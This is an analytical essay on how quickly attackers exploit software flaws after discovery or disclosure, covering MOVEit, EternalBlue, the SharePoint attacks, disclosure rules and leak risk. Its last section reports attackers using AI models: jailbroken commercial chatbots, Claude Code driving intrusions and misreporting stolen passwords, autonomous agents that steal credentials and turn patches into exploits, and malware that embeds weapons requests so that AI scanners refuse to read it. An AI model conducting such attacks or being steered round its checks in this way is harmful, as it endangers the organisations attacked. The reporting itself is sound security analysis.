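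Heartbleed had a similar limit, because an attacker could easily read a server's memory but still had to find something valuable in it and then use it. Cloudflare publicly challenged people to extract a private key this way, and according to lecture notes from NYU, some succeeded by requesting memory repeatedly and searching the results. A thief with the key could impersonate the website, but would still have to get visitors to connect to the fake one.

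Such a theft might never be discovered, and the stolen key could stay useful long after the site had patched. A website's certificate authenticates its key, so the owner needs to replace both and revoke the old certificate. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that, three weeks after disclosure, owners had left more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates unrevoked. According to the study's website, a fifth of the certificates would remain valid for two years or more if nobody revoked them. Durumeric and colleagues found that 14% of owners who replaced their certificates reused the old key and so gained no protection.

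With Log4Shell, an attacker could break in during the first days, install a backdoor and wait. Wisniewski notes that Sophos had seen Iranian and North Korean attackers do this with earlier flaws, returning months after the victims had patched. Some of the intrusions discovered in January may therefore have begun in December, which would weaken the case for limited capacity. The Board could not settle the matter because many organisations kept no record of Log4j attacks and few had to report them.

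Hidden harm explains missing evidence of spying much better than it explains missing evidence of disruption. A spy may stay unnoticed for years, but ransomware attackers have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid, and a hospital or power company can't easily hide a long shutdown. Serious thefts could have gone unrecorded in the first days after either disclosure, but it is very unlikely that the records missed a wave of destructive attacks.

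## EternalBlue and MOVEit: attackers who prepared in advance

Most attackers learned of Heartbleed and Log4Shell when everyone else did, and then had to find a use for the flaws. Clop, a criminal group that extorts companies, had already worked out how to use a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit when it attacked the program's users in 2023. The criminals behind the 2017 WannaCry outbreak had less of this work to do because they used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had spent years improving and that someone else had apparently stolen and published.

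### MOVEit

Companies and governments use MOVEit Transfer, a program from Progress Software, to send each other large or sensitive files. In 2023 it had a flaw that let outsiders get into a server without logging in. The group Clop exploited the flaw on 27 and 28 May, over the US Memorial Day weekend. It used an automated tool to plant a hidden control page on each server, and copied the files. Progress announced the flaw and released a patch on 31 May. Clop claimed responsibility within a week, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) and the FBI also blamed the group.

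The consulting firm Kroll then searched its clients' old server logs. Its report *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) describes similar activity from almost two years before the attack.

| Date | Activity in the logs |
|---|---|
| 6–18 July 2021 | Slow requests, probably made by hand, for the ID number of the organisation using the server |
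| 27 April 2022 | An automated tool makes such requests for about two hours, reaching two organisations within 24 seconds |
| 15–16 May 2023 | The same requests on a much larger scale, for about 20 hours |
| 22 May 2023 | More requests for ID numbers, for less than 22 minutes |
| 27–28 May 2023 | Mass theft of files |

Clop could tell from the ID numbers whose server it had reached. Kroll linked the early activity to the group through IP addresses. The address from July 2021 was also used that month in an attempted Clop attack on Serv-U, another file-transfer product. The later addresses were close to ones Clop used against a third product, GoAnywhere, in February 2023.

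Kroll had high confidence that the exploit already existed in July 2021, but Clop may not have been ready to steal data from thousands of organisations by then. The early requests retrieved only ID numbers, and the group may still have been building the rest of its tools. Kroll also concluded that the exploit was complete by the time of the GoAnywhere attack, and that Clop chose to run the two campaigns one after the other. The evidence is therefore stronger for a deliberate wait of three or four months than for one of two years.

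Time-to-exploit also depends heavily on what counts as exploitation. In this case, it is −4 days counting from the mass theft and −694 days counting from the first test. Defenders had little chance to notice the tests. SecurityWeek mentions scanning in early March 2023 that may have been related, but the company that saw it reported the connection only after the attacks became known.

Cybersecurity Dive counted at least 100 direct break-ins, which exposed data from nearly 2,300 organisations because many of the companies Clop robbed handled files for others. Colorado State University, for example, did not use MOVEit, but six of its vendors exposed its data. By June 2024, *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, by Emsisoft, listed 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million people, though it had probably counted some people more than once. Emsisoft multiplied the number of people by $165, an average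 cost per stolen record, to illustrate a possible total of $15.8 billion. The calculation is crude, but even a tenth of that total would exceed the $1 billion that California and New York use to define a catastrophic risk.

### Why hold back a working exploit?

Clop had attacked file-transfer products before MOVEit. Coveware helps victims of extortion, and its *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes the group's usual method. Clop buys a zero-day exploit for a widely used product, breaks into as many servers as it can before anyone notices, and then threatens to publish each organisation's data. Unlike traditional ransomware groups, it doesn't encrypt the victims' files. Emsisoft thinks skipping encryption lets Clop steal from more organisations before a patch arrives.

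A mass attack soon reveals the flaw it exploits. Progress released a patch four days after the thefts began, so Clop could expect its exploit to work well for only one weekend. Preparation makes that weekend more profitable, and a holiday weekend gives the thieves more time before anyone responds.

The cost of waiting is that someone else may find the flaw first. Suppose an exploit would earn V today and G after more preparation, and that the chance of losing it in any year is r. Waiting t years pays if

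(1 − r)^t × G > V

Ablon and Bogart found an annual rediscovery rate of 5.7% in a private stockpile. If r is 5.7%, waiting two years is worthwhile when preparation raises the attack's proceeds by at least about 12%. This calculation leaves out the chance that testing reveals the flaw to others and the group's need for money in the meantime. Still, 12% is a small increase for a group that can use the time to automate its attack.

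Limited staff may be another reason Clop attacked GoAnywhere and MOVEit one after the other. Extortion involves a separate negotiation with each victim who responds, and in June 2023 Clop told MOVEit users to get in touch by email. Attacking both products together would have given it two sets of victims to deal with at once. This explanation fits the order of the attacks, but nobody outside the group knows whether it is correct.

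The payment rates below are Coveware's estimates, based only on cases it handled. Multiplying them by the number of affected organisations gives a rough estimate of how many paid.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | At least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
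| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | – |

MOVEit had a low payment rate, but it may have produced more payers than either earlier campaign. Later campaigns went worse for Clop. In 2025 it stole sensitive business data through Oracle's E-Business Suite, and most victims could not work out what it had taken. Coveware saw some of the lowest payment rates of any Clop campaign, even though these conditions should have favored extortion. Clop has continued its attacks despite this. Kovacs (2026), in *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*, reported in August that the group had named Shell and Philips among its latest alleged victims.

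Clop's main difficulty now seems to be getting victims to pay. An AI model that finds flaws cheaply would not change that, but it would save the group the price of buying an exploit, reportedly a few hundred thousand dollars for the Accellion exploit, and could let it attack more often.

A public AI release also gives attackers less reason to wait. Clop could wait to exploit the MOVEit flaw because few others were likely to find it. Holding back a flaw found with a newly released model is much riskier, since anyone else with the model may find it too. Groups with older private exploits might also act sooner if they expect defenders to start finding those flaws. But some would probably still wait for a better moment, so a first month without attacks would be weak evidence that nobody had found a harmful use for the model.

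### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files over a network. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post article, cites former employees who said the NSA used the exploit for more than five years. Early versions crashed so many computers that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, and a senior supervisor had to approve every target. The NSA later made it more stable. One former employee said gathering intelligence with it was like "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept the exploit.

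In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue as part of a much larger collection on 14 April (CERT-EU, 2019). WannaCry began spreading four weeks later, on 12 May.

WannaCry's makers combined EternalBlue with code that spread it automatically between computers and software that encrypted files for ransom. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices, and affected more than 300,000 computers in total, according to SC Magazine. A second global attack, NotPetya, also used tools from the leak. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), each attack caused billions of dollars in damage.

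The leak led to the WannaCry disaster four weeks later. The first hostile use probably came sooner, since many attackers rushed to try the leaked tools, according to Symantec's *Buckeye*. WannaCry did much more visible damage than Log4Shell did in its first weeks. Log4Shell's attackers had to adapt their exploit to each product that used Log4j, while EternalBlue worked against a standard part of Windows, and the NSA had already done the slow work of making it reliable. WannaCry also found new victims by itself, so its makers didn't need to choose them.

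Microsoft released the patch about two months before WannaCry, but many owners of Windows computers had not installed it by then. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the NSA was right to warn Microsoft, but that a senior official should also have told the public how serious the flaw was. Critics asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the tools before Microsoft had a patch.

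### A spy group with related tools

At least one other attacker had tools of this kind before the leak. Symantec found that Buckeye, an espionage group that CERT-EU describes as Chinese, used a variant of the NSA-linked backdoor DoublePulsar on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar. The group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium.

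Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two unpatched Windows flaws. Two exploits in the later leak used the first flaw, but EternalBlue did not. The second flaw was Buckeye's own, and Microsoft did not patch it until March 2019. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also differed from the leaked one and could run on newer versions of Windows.

How Buckeye got the tools is unknown. Symantec thought the group might have captured them in network traffic during an attack and built its own version. Symantec found less support for a theft from a server or a leak by an insider. If Symantec is right, the NSA could have lost control of the tools by using them, however well it guarded its own computers.

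Buckeye is the best example here of an attacker ready to use a capability it had not invented. It already had targets, malware to deliver the new tool, and a zero-day to complete the exploit. By September 2016 it had a better version that worked on more computers. Nobody knows when Buckeye obtained the tools, so its speed is uncertain: it could have spent a week or a year on them before the Hong Kong attack.

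### Who decides whether the US government keeps a flaw

US agencies that discover a zero-day use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying, police work or military operations. "Equities" are each agency's interests in the decision. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, explains how the process works.

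The agency that found the flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other members of a review board, including the CIA, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, they vote. After a decision to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the product's maker. The board reconsiders each secret flaw every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting it. The board can also tell only selected organisations about a flaw or limit how agencies use it.

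The government created the process in 2010, but until 2014 only the NSA reviewed flaws, under its own internal procedure. So the NSA was probably the only agency deciding whether to keep EternalBlue during the first years the flaw was used. A revised charter put the National Security Council in charge in 2017. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

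One of the factors is the risk to the public and to critical infrastructure. A flaw in a widely used program could do more harm, but it also gives spies more targets. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, called the decision a balancing act for this reason. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that officials can measure the risk. She points out that even a software maker often doesn't know how many other companies have built its code into medical devices or banking machines.

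Defenders of the process say the government needs to keep some flaws secret. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing all of them would be "unilateral disarmament". Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, wanted to keep some for use against "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go undetected (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of "stockpiling" flaws they can't protect (Fortune, 2017) and compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles.

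Officials also say that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but the public can't check this. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. Ten were flaws that the board had previously decided to keep. The appendix does not give the number still secret, and the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws the vendors patched.

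Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would be only mildly reassuring. It counts every flaw equally, but one withheld flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than dozens of minor ones. It also leaves out flaws that never go through review, including those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Sellers ask for these agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so these flaws may be among the most likely to reach another attacker.

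New America's Open Technology Institute, which had long pressed for reform of a "highly secretive" process, welcomed the publication of the revised charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). But the charter is a policy rather than a law, so a president can change it. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

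*After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI will uncover so many more flaws. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser when the government revived the process in 2014. The board took a full year to make 39 disclosures, while the AI system TitanCA alone has found 203 zero-days. Agencies could hardly debate and vote on each of so many flaws, especially if they get new models early and use them to search for more.

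## The SharePoint attacks of 2025: when advance warning may reach attackers

Software makers often tell security companies about a flaw before the patch comes out, so that the companies can prepare to block attacks. But any of those companies could pass the details to an attacker. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint the day before a patch came out. By then, some of Microsoft's partners had known about the flaws for almost two weeks. The evidence that a partner leaked them is circumstantial, but Microsoft has since limited what some Chinese companies receive.

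### From the contest to the mass attacks

Organisations use SharePoint to store and share documents. The attacks worked only on copies running on customers' own servers, not on Microsoft's cloud version. The exploit, later named ToolShell, combined a flaw that let an outsider pose as a legitimate user with another that let the outsider run code on the server.

The contest details below come from Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks*. The dates of the private warnings come from Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, and the information about the finder's public post comes from Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770*. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the attacks. ProPublica and SiliconANGLE (2025) give the dates of the two rounds of patches, and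 Cyber Security News gives the date of the Energy Department break-in.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a Vietnamese researcher, breaks into SharePoint at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, wins $100,000 and explains the method to Microsoft in private |
| 24 June | Microsoft sends security companies a first warning |
| 3 July | Second warning |
| 7 July | Third warning, and the earliest known attempts to exploit the flaws |
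| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 10 July | Khoa publicly names the exploit and says it needs only one request |
| 18 July | Attackers reach the US Department of Energy, and one group begins deploying ransomware |
| 19 July | Microsoft publicly warns of the attacks |
| 21 July | Microsoft releases a second patch |

The patch of 8 July was incomplete, and attackers soon found a way around it, so even a customer who installed it immediately could lose control of a server ten days later. The second patch at first covered only two of the three supported versions. In a SANS Internet Storm Center podcast on 22 July, Ullrich (2025) told anyone running the third version to assume that attackers were already inside.

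As with Heartbleed, customers whose servers had been broken into had to replace stolen keys as well as install the patch. The stolen keys were machine keys, which SharePoint uses to check that certain data is genuine.

Microsoft named three groups. Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon are Chinese state groups. Linen Typhoon mostly steals intellectual property, and Violet Typhoon spies on people such as former officials and on organisations such as think tanks. The third group, Storm-2603, was the one that deployed ransomware. Microsoft had moderate confidence that it was also based in China.

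Other attackers followed. Mandiant counted at least two groups that used the workaround before the second patch and three more that used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security. Eye Security found more than 400 compromised systems. One victim was the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, though its parent, the Department of Energy, said the effect was minimal because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud.

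The scale of the attacks on 7 July is less clear. *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025) describes a "massive global campaign" that day, but Microsoft wrote only that its analysis suggested attempts as early as that date. The ransomware and the Energy Department break-in date from 18 July. It seems that a few well-resourced attackers were ready before the patch, but that much of the known damage came at least ten days after it.

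### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008. An antivirus maker in the program, for example, can use advance warning of a flaw to write a rule that recognises attacks on it. Its customers then have some protection when the patch appears, even if they take weeks to install it. The rule is especially useful if the patch turns out to be incomplete.

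In 2025 the programme had around 100 members, according to The Wire China. Most received warnings 24 hours before a patch was released, and a smaller, vetted group received them up to two weeks before. Members could also get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw and would save an attacker much of the work.

At least 19 members were Chinese. Twelve also supported a database of flaws that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, and ten of those were in a tier that has to submit at least 20 flaws a year. These companies therefore dealt regularly with an agency that hacks foreign targets. They could have passed on Microsoft's warnings, but this does not show that any of them did.

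A member had leaked before. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and could no longer take part. In 2021 Microsoft also investigated two Chinese members over a suspected leak, after Hafnium and other state-linked groups carried out one of the worst attacks on Microsoft's customers.

### The evidence for a leak

Dustin Childs works at the Zero Day Initiative, which studies software flaws for the security company Trend Micro. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes him as saying that "a leak happened here somewhere". He pointed to the timing and to the attackers' ability to get around the patch.

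The timing is suspicious, but a coincidence is quite possible. There were 53 days from the contest demonstration to the eve of the patch, counting both, and the last 14 came after Microsoft's first warning. If some attackers had found the flaws on their own and were equally likely to start on any of the 53 days, the chance of their starting in the last 14 would be 14/53, or about 26%. It would be higher in practice, because they would have needed time to build the exploit. The chance of their starting on the last day, 7 July, would be only about 2%, which is better evidence for a leak. But 7 July is just the earliest date Microsoft found, and there may have been earlier attempts.

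It also matters which companies received the first warning. A skilled team could have built an exploit in the 13 days from 24 June, since nearly a third of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's records took a week or less. A company with only 24 hours' notice would have learned of the flaws at about the time the attacks began. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Chinese members had "at least 24 hours", which leaves open whether any of them had two weeks.

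The workaround is weaker evidence than Childs suggested. Attackers who could get around the patch on 7 July would probably have known what it would contain, but Microsoft linked that day's attempts to the two original flaws. Attackers could have studied the patch after its release and found the workaround by 18 July.

Experts who spoke to The Wire China also found it unusual that several groups attacked at once. This suggests that the groups got the exploit from the same source, but that source could have been a Chinese agency or contractor that had found the flaws on its own.

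Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable offered another explanation. A researcher had reproduced the exploit with the help of Google's AI model Gemini, and the attackers might have done something similar. Reproducing a known attack is easier than discovering one, so the researcher's result doesn't show that Gemini could have found the flaws by itself. But the contest had already shown that someone could break into SharePoint, which would have encouraged other skilled teams to look for flaws.

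If there was a leak, it may not have come from MAPP. BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities* notes Microsoft's use of employees in China to maintain SharePoint. Trend Micro ran the contest, so some of its staff presumably knew the details too. A leak is a plausible explanation, especially given the programme's history, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one happened or who was responsible.

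### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft gave its partners no guidance on the two further flaws behind the workaround. Childs thought the company might have stopped trusting the programme or been too busy with the patches.

Microsoft also changed the programme's rules in July, Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported in August. The new limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now receive a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington was not familiar with the details but called cybersecurity a "common challenge" that countries should address together.

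Microsoft has also changed its notice periods. Every new member used to start with 24 hours' notice, but that starting tier is now only for companies not covered by a mandatory disclosure law. Another tier, presumably for companies that are covered, provides only general information, six hours ahead.

Six hours is little time for an attacker to build an exploit or for an antivirus company to write and test a rule, so Microsoft's customers in China may be less well protected. Dakota Cary, a China consultant at the security company SentinelOne, described Microsoft as balancing these customers' safety against the risk of attacks on everyone else. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, thought having Chinese members was still useful because it gave the United States a better view of what China could do. In *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information*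 (2025), by contrast, the Washington think tank FDD wanted other companies to restrict access as well.

The new limits can't stop attackers who find flaws themselves or study patches after release. SharePoint has remained a target. In August 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) warned of attacks on two new flaws.

### China's 48-hour rule

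The Chinese law that most worried Microsoft's critics took effect in September 2021. According to *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a company doing business in China must report any flaw it discovers in its own products, or in products it uses, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Researchers may not publish a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it.

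The ministry has to share the reports with China's police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC gives access to its partners, which include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. A channel meant for defenders can therefore pass reports to organisations that carry out attacks.

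Alibaba Cloud's experience after Log4Shell shows how the rule conflicts with coordinated disclosure. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with the company to punish it for telling Apache about the flaw but not the government, according to a news story that Cary and Del Rosso cite. If the company had reported the flaw to the ministry within 48 hours of telling Apache, the ministry would have known by 26 November 2021, 13 days before the public did and two weeks before the official fix.

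There is good evidence that China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, has used reported software flaws in attacks. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws from its own database to hacking teams and delayed their publication. The USCC, a US congressional commission, also concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the ministry exploits flaws people submit to the government.

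The effect of the 2021 rule is harder to measure. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after it took effect and thought the rule was a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso pointed out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also found a worrying drop in reports from a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, which published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about these flaws, the database should have published them once the patches came out. At least one foreign company reported its own flaws to the ministry and was told of none in return.

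The rule could also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see all the reports, they can write detection rules before a patch exists, but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. The two researchers still advised the United States not to copy the system. They argued that the US government can't defend private networks and that makers were already patching flaws in about nine days, so officials would have little time to use a report. A shared database would also be an attractive target for foreign spies.

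### Europe's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, explains the process. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. The first report goes to one country's incident response team, which forwards it to the teams in other member states where the product is available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy at once.

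The European rule sets a shorter deadline than China's, but the duty is much narrower. China's rule covers flaws that attackers may not know about yet, so a leak could start the attacks. Under the European rule, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, and a leak would reveal it to others. That could still be serious, since a spy group may use a flaw against a few targets while a ransomware group would use it against hundreds.

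Cary and Del Rosso wrote about a possible American database, but their warning about spies applies equally to a European collection of flaws that may not yet have a patch. Manufacturers may also struggle to meet the deadline. Many companies don't have an accurate list of the software in their own products, according to Doc McConnell, a former US cybersecurity official now at the company Finite State (*In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates*, The IT Nerd, 2026). These companies may be unable to tell within hours whether a flaw affects them.

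The Act provides some protection against leaks. In exceptional circumstances, a manufacturer can limit ENISA to part of a report until the national team releases the rest. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), a national team may also delay sharing a report with the other teams in some cases. The security company AISLE (2026) announced that it had used AI to check the reporting platform's code for flaws before the first deadline.

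The platform opened on the day the duty began, but with limited features. Manufacturers have to type each report into a web form because the platform can't yet receive reports directly from their own systems. The platform will start accepting voluntary reports of flaws and near misses later.

Faster reporting may make little difference to organisations that are slow to patch. In November, *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 45% of the IT service providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to patch critical systems. Saving a day or two at the start matters much less to their customers than the months spent waiting for the patch.

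### How much risk each recipient adds

Each additional recipient of a warning may protect more people, but it is also another possible source of a leak. If n recipients each have an independent chance p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 80 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. Halving the list to 40 lowers the chance to 33%. If an EU report went to one team in each of the 27 member states and to ENISA, the chance would be about 25%.

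MAPP's record suggests that 1% may be too high for an ordinary warning. If the programme had about 100 members throughout its first 17 years, its one confirmed leak, in 2012, is a rate of one per 1,700 member-years. At that rate, 80 members would have about a 5% chance of a leak in a year. If the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025 were also real, the chance rises to about 13%. These figures leave out any leaks that nobody noticed, and a secret unusually valuable to spies is more likely to get out than an average one.

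The formula also gives every recipient the same chance of leaking, although some are much riskier than others. If one of the 80 has a 50% chance of leaking and the other 79 have a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one leak is about 54%, almost the same as before, but removing that one recipient cuts it to under 8%. Choosing recipients carefully can therefore reduce the risk far more than shortening the list at random. This is the best argument for Microsoft's decision to treat companies differently if their government can demand what they know.

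Whether to include a particular company depends on how many people it protects as well as on how likely it is to leak. Adding one more recipient to a list of n is worthwhile if

B > p × (1 − p)^n × L

where B is the harm its customers would avoid and L is the harm a leak would cause. A company whose software runs on 100 million computers may justify a risk that a small one does not. L also depends on timing, since a leak two weeks before the patch gives attackers long enough to build an exploit, while a leak six hours before gives them little advantage over everyone who studies the patch.

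The same calculation applies to giving companies or government agencies early access to an AI model. Companies had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which some people used without authorisation, and government agencies receive early access under the US order of June 2026. But attackers with access to a model can keep using it to find new flaws until the developer cuts them off, whereas a software warning loses most of its value to them once customers have installed the patch.

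## How soon attackers took up AI models

Attackers have started using new AI tools within months of release, and at least once within weeks. The earliest uses did little harm, and nearly three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the first reported spying campaign in which a model did most of the work. There is much less evidence on attackers' use of AI models than on their use of software flaws, because a break-in often leaves traces of the flaw but may leave none of the model.

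### From chatbots to malware

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were sharing malicious programs they had written with its help, some of them posted before the end of December. The first known misuse came about four weeks after release. The programs were simple, and some of their authors seemed barely able to code. The posts show that people were trying to misuse ChatGPT, but not that anyone had attacked a victim.

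Criminals also began selling their own chatbots. In February 2026 Google found that one of these services, Xanthorox, claimed to run an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial models that the big developers had already released.

For a long time, attackers used AI mainly to save time on ordinary work such as research and fixing code. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a change over the previous year, in which attackers had begun to deploy malware that used AI while it was running and could alter its own behaviour partway through an attack. (GTIG is the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which also draws on Mandiant's investigations.)

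### Two campaigns with Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming tool, as a limited preview in February 2025. It can run commands on a computer as well as write code, so it can carry out parts of an intrusion that a chatbot could only explain.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used it to help break in, choose what to steal and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

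In mid-September Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes works for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

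Claude Code had been available for six or seven months by then, so neither campaign is evidence that attackers were waiting to use it on release day. The attackers may have started long before Anthropic noticed them, or they may have needed the more capable models that Anthropic added to the tool after its release.

### A zero-day exploit that AI probably helped to write

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Several prominent criminals were planning a mass attack on users of a popular open-source program for administering computers over the web. Their script could bypass two-factor authentication, the second check many services make after a password, but it still required a valid username and password. Google warned the program's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

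The researchers inferred the use of AI from the script. It had long comments like those in a tutorial, formatting typical of a textbook, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. The type of flaw also pointed to AI. The programmer had written an exception to the second check, based on a mistaken assumption about what the software could trust. Older automatic tools mostly look for crashes and mishandled data, so they tend to miss this kind of error. A language model can work out what the programmer intended and notice that the code does something else.

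Google had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The evidence that AI helped to exploit it is stronger, since a person could have noticed the faulty exception and then asked a model to write the script. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another, so readers cannot tell how long after the model's release the criminals began using it.

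States were using AI on a larger scale by then. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits, which gave it a larger collection of exploits than would have been practical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Malware used against Ukrainian organisations contained AI-written filler code and comments explaining that the filler was unused. The filler probably served to disguise the malware's purpose.

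### From six-hour thefts to automatic exploits

Google's next threat report, published on 8 September, covered April to June. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the report's main case. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions to create agents. The agents stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations in under six hours, fixing their own errors without an operator. Mandiant worked this out while investigating the original break-in.

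The six hours cover the whole operation, including the time to build it. Nobody can calculate how long after the model's release the misuse began, because the reports don't name the chatbot.

Google also found an exposed server running an agent system called Recon. According to CyberInsider, Recon could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. A well-resourced espionage group linked to China had less success. It used Gemini to design an agent that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself, but never managed to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

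Some criminals had also found a way to use AI safeguards against defenders. They hid extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons in their malware, probably so that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code.

In September Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but by the report of 16 November it had. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the old code with the new, looked for the flaw the patch removed, wrote an exploit and ran it, without needing a person's approval for any step.

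The operator wrote notes in Russian and seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Data stolen from victims was on the same server, so at least some attacks had succeeded. But the server also held more conventional hacking tools, and it isn't clear how many of the thefts depended on exploit_agent. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one note in the configuration file called the system a "pilot", so the operator may have only just started using it.

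Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch greatly narrows the search. This complicates the case for giving defenders access first. Whenever defenders fix a flaw, they produce a patch, and attackers with a similar model can turn that patch into an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't installed it.

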